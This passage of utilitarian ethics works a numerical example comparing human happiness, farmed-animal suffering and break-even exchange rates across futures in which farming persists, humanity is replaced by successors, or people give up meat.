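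Suppose humanity lasts another 1,000 years, with 20 units of happiness and 1 of suffering a year, and farmed animals have 19 units of suffering a year. If farming lasts throughout, the break-even rate is 1. If it ends after 100 years, total suffering is 1,000 + 1,900 = 2,900 and the rate is 20,000/2,900, or about 6.9. If the two outcomes are equally likely, expected suffering is 11,450 and the rate is about 1.7, much closer to the result for farming that lasts throughout.

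People could also end animal farming without ending humanity, which in the example would bring the break-even rate back to 20. Someone with an exchange rate of 10 who would choose replacement over permanent farming should therefore prefer a future in which people give up meat to both. Only someone with a rate above 20 would still rank replacement first. Wild animals could shift all these results in either direction, depending on whether their lives are good and whether people or machines would leave more of them alive. Any suffering that the successors caused or prevented could also shift the results either way.
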